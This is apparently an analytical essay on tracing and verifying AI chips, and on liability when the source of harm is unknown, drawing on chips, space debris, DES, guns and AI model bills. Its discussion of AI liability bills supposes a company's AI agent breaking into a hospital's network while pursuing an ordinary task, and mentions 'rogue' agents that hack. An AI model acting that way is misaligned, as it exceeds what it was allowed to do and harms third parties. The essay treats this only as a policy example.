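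Nvidia's monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, began as a maintenance tool. In December 2025 Nvidia described it as optional and said that its chips have no hardware tracking. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require the software at "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States, but it has not given a start date. The software already monitors more than 100,000 chips, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). That is about 0.5% of the 20.2 million advanced chips worldwide.

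The software estimates a chip's location partly from the time its messages take to arrive, as EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports. Signals can't travel faster than light, so each millisecond between a server's challenge and the chip's reply allows at most 150 km between them. If a server in Singapore gets a signed reply in 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 750 km and can't be in Shanghai, about 3,800 km away. An owner can delay a reply to make a chip appear farther away than it is, but can't make it appear nearer. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, because the owner may have delayed it or the network may be busy.

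Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best. This is enough to show which country a chip is in, except near a border. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that a worldwide network of several dozen answering servers would cost under $1 million over several years.

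A smuggler won't install the software, but missing reports can also be useful. If Nvidia sold a company 1,000 chips and receives reports from only 900, it knows where to send an inspector. This works only if someone compares the reports with sales records, just as a gun trace needs a dealer's files as well as a serial number. Nvidia says it will also continue to visit customers to check on its products.

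### The Chip Security Act and related bills

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require such checks on advanced chips sent abroad. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*) gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has diverted a chip. The department could choose among location signals, on-site audits and other methods.

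Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, objects that the bill's "periodic" inspections would let owners move chips before inspectors arrive. Nuclear inspectors avoid this by giving little notice. The objection is sound, although the Commerce Department could presumably require surprise visits when it writes the rules.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, told Congress in March 2026 that the bill's requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's staff privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, but Nvidia's November announcement makes the claim of infeasibility harder to believe.

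Congressional leaders plan to attach the bill and two others to the annual defence act. One, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban for at least 18 months sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. The other, the MATCH Act, would restrict chipmaking equipment. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that on 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include them. Congress had not yet passed the package.

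None of these measures would reveal which model a chip is running. A chip in an approved data centre in Malaysia could run an undocumented derivative of a dangerous model and still pass the location check.

### Verifying training for international agreements

Some researchers hope chips could eventually help rival governments verify limits on AI development. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance every training run above a certain amount of compute. Each side would need evidence that the other's declarations were true and complete.

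One method is to record the training. The developer saves the model's weights at regular intervals and gives an outside body a hash of each saved copy, along with a record of the data used. An inspector later picks some intervals at random, repeats the training from one saved copy to the next, and checks that the result matches. If the developer falsified 10% of the intervals and repeating the training always exposed a false interval, checking 30 would catch the developer 96% of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰). If only 1% were false, the chance would fall to 26%, and the inspector would have to check about 300 to reach 95%.

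A record of a model's training would also identify its parent, because the record starts with the weights the developer started from. Unlike a fingerprint, it would show which of two related models came first. But developers have to keep the record during training, and someone hiding a model's parent has no reason to do so. The record also can't rule out a second, secret training run. The method is still at the research stage, partly because repeating the training is expensive and the hardware doesn't always produce exactly the same numbers.

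*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses a different problem, that two governments may not trust each other's chips. It proposes recording all the data that enters and leaves a cluster, without a processor that both sides have to trust. The recordings would give inspectors evidence of how the cluster was used, but inspectors would still have to judge whether that use was allowed.

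Chips could also count their own calculations, which would give regulators an independent check on the training compute that developers report. Today's chips have counters for this, but they are meant for finding faults and are not protected against a dishonest owner. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If work began now, they would become widespread sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

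Daley worries most that stronger verification also reveals more secrets. Even a series of yes-or-no attestations could show how often a laboratory runs experiments. The laboratory then wants to share less, which leaves more doubt, and opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more access. Daley compares this with the 1963 nuclear test-ban talks, in which the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Negotiators could not establish from the technical evidence which number was enough.

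Timing matters especially for open-weight models. Daley points out that if a system detects a forbidden run only after someone has copied the finished model, the detection provides information but comes too late to serve as a warning.

### Attacks by people who have the chip

All these uses assume that the signing key stays secret. In 2025 several research teams with physical access to servers undermined the attestation systems of some widely used processors. Anyone who obtains a signing key can forge a validly signed report for software that never ran. A forger in Singapore could also answer a location check on behalf of a chip in Shanghai.

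Intel and AMD, which make the processors, replied that they did not design these protections to resist this kind of physical attack. That is a reasonable answer to a hospital renting a server from a large cloud company, which has little motive to attack its own machines. It is much less reassuring to a government, because the person it wants to check often has the chip.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that the protection chips need depends on who might attack them. A company trying to avoid paperwork will mostly look for software flaws, which makers can fix. A well-funded group might physically attack a few chips. A state could take a chip apart in a laboratory, but not thousands of them, so its more realistic option is to corrupt the design or manufacture of a whole batch. The paper recommends hardware that shows signs of tampering, like the seals nuclear inspectors use,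 instead of tamper-proof hardware. Inspectors could then open a random sample of chips.

Makers can also revoke the certificate of a stolen key, but only once they know about the theft.

### Objections to monitoring chips

Privacy is the most immediate objection for companies that own chips. Fleet Intelligence collects data on power use, performance and faults, which might reveal a lot about a business to a competitor or a foreign government. Nvidia has published the source code of the software that customers install, which can read data but not change settings. Customers can therefore see what it sends, though not what Nvidia does with the data. A regulator that only wants to know which model is running could ask for much less, such as a signed yes or no. Daley wants independent testers to measure how much information such a system leaks before any government relies on it.

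Nvidia also decides which of its own chips pass attestation. Its service compares each chip's measurements with the expected values and reports the result. Customers in other countries may worry that Nvidia, or the American government acting through it, could fail chips for political reasons. Publishing the expected values would let other organisations run the same check.

The worry is more serious if a failed check can switch the chip off. One published design would cut a chip to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expired. Export Compliance Daily (2025) reports that Nvidia opposed such controls in August 2025, arguing that hackers could exploit them and that there is "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor". That argument is strong against remote switches but weaker against attestation, which only reports what a chip is running. Some researchers would require several governments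 to approve any shutdown, but nobody has built a working version. Until one exists, governments would do better to require reports and leave enforcement to courts and inspectors.

Most chips in use today also lack some of these features. Fleet Intelligence can attest the Blackwell generation and its successor, Vera Rubin, but not the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100. A rule for new chips would miss the ones people already own, just as the proposed controls on 3D printers would miss existing printers. Supporters answer that data centres replace chips every few years and that inspectors can count the old ones in the meantime. But consumer cards are too numerous to inspect and already powerful enough to run a model like Nemotron 3 Nano.

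Chips from other countries pose the hardest problem. An attestation from a Chinese chip would depend on a Chinese company's certificates, which American officials might not accept, and Chinese officials have the same reason to doubt Nvidia's. Beijing has already denounced the three American bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Recording a cluster's data traffic or measuring its power use from outside would not require trusting either country's chips, but both sides would have to let the equipment in.

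For now, a few companies design nearly all advanced chips, and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost all of them. Governments could therefore require new features in most of the world's supply by dealing with a handful of firms. This may not last, because strict export controls give China a stronger reason to build its own chip industry. If it succeeds before secure counters and attestation are widespread, American rules will reach a shrinking share of the chips that run models.

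## Liability when the source of harm cannot be identified

When a harmful object cannot be traced to anyone through records, fingerprints or chips, its victims have nobody to sue. Whoever was responsible pays nothing and so has less reason to take care in future.

### The arithmetic of deterrence

The economist Gary Becker set out the usual account of deterrence in 1968. Someone thinking of breaking a rule weighs the gain against

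expected penalty = chance of being identified and punished × sanction

Suppose a company's carelessness causes $1 million of harm. The company will take all of that harm into account only if the expected penalty is also $1 million, so the sanction has to be $1 million divided by the chance that the company is identified.

| Chance of identification | Sanction needed for $1 million of harm |
|---|---|
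| 80% | $1.25 million |
| 40% | $2.5 million |
| 10% | $10 million |
| 1% | $100 million |

If the chance of identifying the source of harm falls from 80% to 10%, the sanction must be eight times as large to deter equally. This looks attractive to governments because writing a larger fine into a statute costs nothing, while better tracing is expensive.

Raising penalties can offset a low chance of identification only up to the amount the defendant can pay. If a company with $2 million in assets causes $1 million in harm and has a 10% chance of being identified, its expected penalty is at most $200,000, a fifth of the harm, however large the statutory fine. Lawyers call a defendant who cannot pay the full penalty *judgment-proof*, and many home gunmakers and anonymous model uploaders probably are. Courts may also refuse to impose a fine of 100 times the harm, and studies of crime generally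 find that people respond more to the likelihood of being caught than to the severity of the punishment.

A larger sanction can also make identification less likely, because it gives people more reason to file off a serial number or leave a parent field blank. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a White House task force told AI developers to disclose incidents involving their models immediately or face unspecified consequences. A large company has a reason to comply, since investigators may find out anyway, but someone running a downloaded model under a false name has almost none.

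### The space treaties

Under the *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1972), a launching state is absolutely liable for damage its space object causes on the Earth's surface or to aircraft in flight, so the victim doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. If the object damages another state's spacecraft in orbit, the launching state is liable only if the damage was its fault or the fault of people for whom it is responsible. A launching state is one that launches an object, pays another to launch it, or provides the territory or facility for the launch, so one satellite can have several launching states.

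The Convention has produced one formal claim, according to Orbital Radar's *Liability Convention*. In January 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor, scattered radioactive debris across northern Canada. Canada claimed about C$6 million, and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million in 1981. Canada knew whose satellite it was and didn't have to prove fault.

A claim for a satellite hit by an untracked fragment would fail because the claimant could neither identify the launching state nor prove that it was at fault. ESA never learned what struck Sentinel-1A, so it had no launching state to claim against. Under the Liability Convention, a state that can't identify the launching state at first has a year to claim from the date when it does, or reasonably should have done. Under the Registration Convention of the mid-1970s, states with tracking facilities should help to identify an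 object that has caused damage, as far as feasible. But they can't help much if none of their sensors ever recorded the object's orbit.

Even if investigators could identify every fragment in the catalogue and every victim could then prove fault, the chance of liability would be only about 3%, because the catalogue holds about 3% as many objects as the estimated population larger than 1 cm. By Becker's formula, the sanction would have to be about 33 times the harm for the expected penalty to equal the harm. The Liability Convention provides only for restoring the victim to its earlier position, so the expected penalty is at most about 3% of the harm.

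Proving fault is difficult even when both objects are known. In 2009 Cosmos 2251, a dead Russian satellite, collided with Iridium 33, a working American satellite that could manoeuvre. No treaty obliged either owner to prevent the collision, and neither country made a formal claim. If a fragment from a 1970s explosion caused damage, the victim would have to show that the fragment's owner was at fault by the standards of the time.

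The encyclopedia article *Outer Space Liability for Damages* points out that the liability clause of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty does not explicitly require fault, but a claimant under that clause still has to show whose object did the damage.

Under the Liability Convention, if objects from two states collide and damage a third state's property, and nobody can establish how much each was at fault, the two states split the compensation equally. The rule applies only if both states are identified. If the damage occurs in orbit, the third state must also prove that at least one of them was at fault.

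### Dividing the bill among possible sources

Courts have sometimes held several defendants liable when the victim could not prove which one caused the harm. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He could not show whose gun it came from, so the California Supreme Court held both hunters liable unless either could prove that he had not caused the injury.

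The same court went further in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell developed tumours that she blamed on DES, a synthetic hormone her mother had taken to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES to the same formula, and decades later Sindell couldn't find out which one had made her mother's pills. The court allowed her to sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay damages in proportion to its market share unless it proved it could not have made those pills. One company had already left the case by showing that it didn't make DES until after her birth.

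This *market-share liability* gives roughly the right result over many cases if the products are equally dangerous. A company that sold 20% of the pills caused about 20% of the injuries, and it pays about what it would have paid if every victim had known who made their pills. The result is very different if one company's product is safer. In the table, two companies each sell half of the products, and each injury costs $100,000.

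| Company | Injuries caused | Payment if every source is known | Payment by market share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10 | $1 million | $5 million |
| Careless | 90 | $9 million | $5 million |

Market-share liability also weakens the incentive to improve safety. If the careful company prevented its last ten injuries, the total would fall to 90 and its own payment to $4.5 million. It would save $500,000 by preventing $1 million of harm. In general, a company saves only its market share of any harm it prevents, so a company with 2% of sales would save 2 cents for each dollar of harm it prevented.

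Under European product law, if a consumer can't identify the maker of a defective product, the supplier is liable unless it promptly names the maker or its own supplier. This gives suppliers a reason to keep records of where their products came from. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive extends these rules to software and covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026.

### Compensation funds

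Oil spills at sea, like debris strikes, can be hard to trace, because the ship may be gone before anyone sees the oil. Under a 1992 treaty, an international fund pays for spills from tankers when the owner is unknown, can't pay or has reached a legal limit on liability. The money comes from companies and other bodies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year. In February 2021 tar washed up along much of Israel's Mediterranean coast. Nobody established which ship had spilled it, but the fund's member states agreed to treat it as a spill from an unknown tanker and pay claims.

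The claimants had to show only that the oil came from a tanker, which is much easier than identifying the ship. But the fund does little to deter spills, because oil importers contribute according to how much oil they receive, and careful sailing by the tankers hardly changes that amount. Deterrence has to come from inspections and from prosecutions when investigators identify the ship.

Claimants to a similar fund for debris would have to show that an artificial fragment hit the satellite, when a meteoroid or an electrical fault might have disabled it. This would be difficult because few damaged satellites return to Earth for examination. The fund could instead presume that debris was responsible at altitudes and sizes where models indicate that it greatly outnumbers meteoroids, and accept that it would sometimes pay for damage that debris did not cause.

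Mark Sundahl, an American law professor, argued in 2000 for applying market-share liability to unidentified debris. How much each country pays would then depend on how the shares are calculated. Suppose one country has left ten intact rocket stages in orbit and another has left two, both of which exploded. If shares followed the number of stages, the first country would pay 83% of any claim, even though, by NASA's break-up model, the second would have produced all of the roughly 19,000 fragments larger than 1 cm.

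Analysts could in principle use ESA's MASTER model to estimate each country's share of the small debris at each altitude. That would be fairer, but MASTER and ORDEM give different estimates for millimetre-sized debris, and the countries with the largest shares would have the strongest reason to contest the figures. The United States, Russia and China produced most of the debris, and no scheme could bind them without their consent.

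### Orbital-use fees

A fee on satellites avoids the problem of attribution, because a regulator can charge a known operator before any harm occurs. Operators launch satellites when they expect a profit, and they ignore most of the extra collision risk that each satellite creates for others. In *Orbital-use fees could more than quadruple the value of the space industry* (2020), Akhil Rao, Matthew Burgess and Daniel Kaffine proposed an annual charge equal to the cost of that risk. In their model, the ideal fee rises by about 14% a year to around $235,000 per satellite in 2040. The industry would then be worth about $3 trillion, compared with $600 billion without the fee, because operators would have fewer collisions and spend less on replacements.

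A flat fee has the same weakness as market-share liability, because an operator who vents leftover fuel would pay the same as one who doesn't. Regulators would therefore need to vary the charge with altitude, mass and disposal plans. The fee would not compensate an owner whose satellite is hit by old debris unless governments put the revenue into a fund. It would work properly only if countries agreed on it, since an operator could otherwise get its licence somewhere cheaper.

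A refundable deposit would reward care more directly. If an operator paid $1 million for each of 5,000 satellites and left 10% of them in orbit, it would lose $500 million. Trackers can see whether an intact satellite has re-entered, so the chance of identification is close to 100% and the deposit doesn't need to be many times the harm. Operators would object to tying up $5 billion for years, though a bond from an insurer could replace most of the cash.

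### Suits against gun makers

Most factory-made guns carry their maker's name, but this rarely makes the maker liable. In the 1990s relatives of people killed with handguns sued a group of manufacturers in New York for negligent marketing, in most cases without having recovered the gun. A jury found three companies liable to one injured victim. The court awarded about $520,000 of a $4 million loss, because the companies' combined market share was about 13%. In 2001, in *Hamilton v. Beretta*, New York's highest court rejected this use of market shares. It reasoned that guns, unlike DES pills, are not identical and that the companies had not all marketed theirs in the same way.

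In 2005 Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which bars most suits against gun makers and dealers over crimes that other people commit with their guns. One exception covers companies that cause the harm by knowingly breaking a law on selling or marketing guns. Mexico relied on this exception when it sued several American manufacturers in 2021, arguing that they helped dealers they knew were supplying traffickers.

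The Supreme Court unanimously rejected Mexico's suit in June 2025, in *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*. Justice Kagan wrote that Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the makers aided illegal sales. The makers sold to wholesalers rather than directly to the suspect dealers, and Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales they assisted. Merely failing to stop bad dealers does not count as helping them. Under the decision, victims usually can't sue the manufacturer, which is easy to identify, and the trafficker they could sue is much harder to find.

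Companies that supply parts for untraceable guns have less protection in practice. Los Angeles couldn't sue the unknown people who assembled ghost guns, so it sued Polymer80, a leading seller of the kits. In 2024 the company and its founders agreed to pay $5 million.

### Developers of open-weight models

The Trump administration prefers to rely on existing liability law for AI. Eastland reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks argue it would work better than new rules, but she found legal experts unsure whether it is strong enough. Courts have few precedents on how careful a developer must be or how to divide responsibility between the developer and the user.

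Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's powers could already support cases against AI companies, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He thinks criminal hacking laws are harder to use because prosecutors may have to prove intent. Ohm also urged Congress to make developers strictly liable, so that victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness.

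The bills before Congress differ in which harms they cover. Senator Josh Hawley's plan makes companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. The bill he introduced with Senator Chris Murphy covers both civil and criminal liability for hacking by AI agents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft published on 2 December 2026, would hold developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this regime ambitious and considers the draft the strongest of three frontier AI bills.

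Under the rule Hashim and colleagues describe, if a company's agent breaks into a hospital's network while trying to finish an ordinary task, the developer would be liable because the break-in was "unintended". If a criminal downloads an open-weight model and tells it to attack the hospital, the developer would apparently not be liable, because the model does what its user intended. Hawley's reckless-design standard could make the developer liable in both cases, but the hospital would have to show that publishing the model was reckless.

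The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced in 2025, would treat a company that deploys an AI system as its developer if the company substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*. This is fair to the original developer, but with open weights it would move liability from an identifiable company to someone who may have uploaded the modified model anonymously.

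California's SB 1047 took nearly the opposite approach in 2024. Developers of the largest models would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm from those models and their derivatives, except derivatives that had been retrained with a great deal of compute. They would also have had to take reasonable care that investigators could trace such harm to the model that caused it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* explains that its successor replaced liability for harms with duties to publish safety information.

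Under any of these rules that reach the original developer of a derivative model, a victim would have to prove which model it was derived from. Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. A fingerprint match could meet that standard when other evidence already points to one developer, but a match found by searching two million models, with no other evidence, would fall far short.

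The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims to obtain evidence and prove causation. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discussed the gaps this left in an interview with Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. The new Product Liability Directive covers some of these gaps, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into its own product is liable for the result, even if it doesn't know who trained the model.

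### The effect on open release

If all developers had to contribute to compensating victims of unidentified models, careful developers would pay for careless ones, as the two-company example shows. Models are also much less alike than DES pills. A small translation model and a large model that can find software flaws might have the same number of downloads, but the large one creates far more risk of hacking.

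Full liability would hurt open developers more than closed ones. A company that sells access to its model can watch for misuse, ban customers and raise its prices to cover insurance. A university that publishes weights can do none of this. Suppose the university estimates a one in 1,000 chance that its model will contribute to a $500 million disaster. Full liability would cost it $500,000 on average, and one bad outcome could ruin it. The benefits of publication go mostly to other people, so the university might keep the weights private even if publishing them would do more good than harm. Opponents of the AI LEAD Act make a broader version of this complaint. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that Hawley's bills would set back American AI and the economy.

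Supporters of shared liability can reply that when nobody is liable, the hospital pays for the loss, though it had even less control over the model than a careful developer did. Charging according to risk can also fix much of the unfairness, for example by exempting models no more capable than those already available for download. *Sindell* let a company escape liability by proving that its pills were not to blame, and the same rule would reward developers who kept good records. That rule works badly for weights, however, because the absence of a fingerprint match doesn't show that a model came from someone else.

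The United States dealt with a similar conflict over vaccines in the 1980s, when lawsuits were driving manufacturers out of the market. Since 1988 a federal programme has paid people injured by vaccines without requiring them to prove negligence, and most claims must go through it before they can go to court. A tax of 75 cents on each dose, for each disease it prevents, funds the programme. Copying this for AI would mean taxing companies that earn money from models, because free downloads produce no revenue to tax. Those companies would then partly pay for harm caused by models that their competitors gave away.

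Conditional protection from lawsuits would cost AI developers less. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, described in VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025), would protect developers from some lawsuits if they disclosed how they trained and specified their models. Lawmakers could add the condition that developers embed a fingerprint in each model and register it before publishing the weights. Gun makers got legal protection in 2005 without having to make their guns easier to trace.
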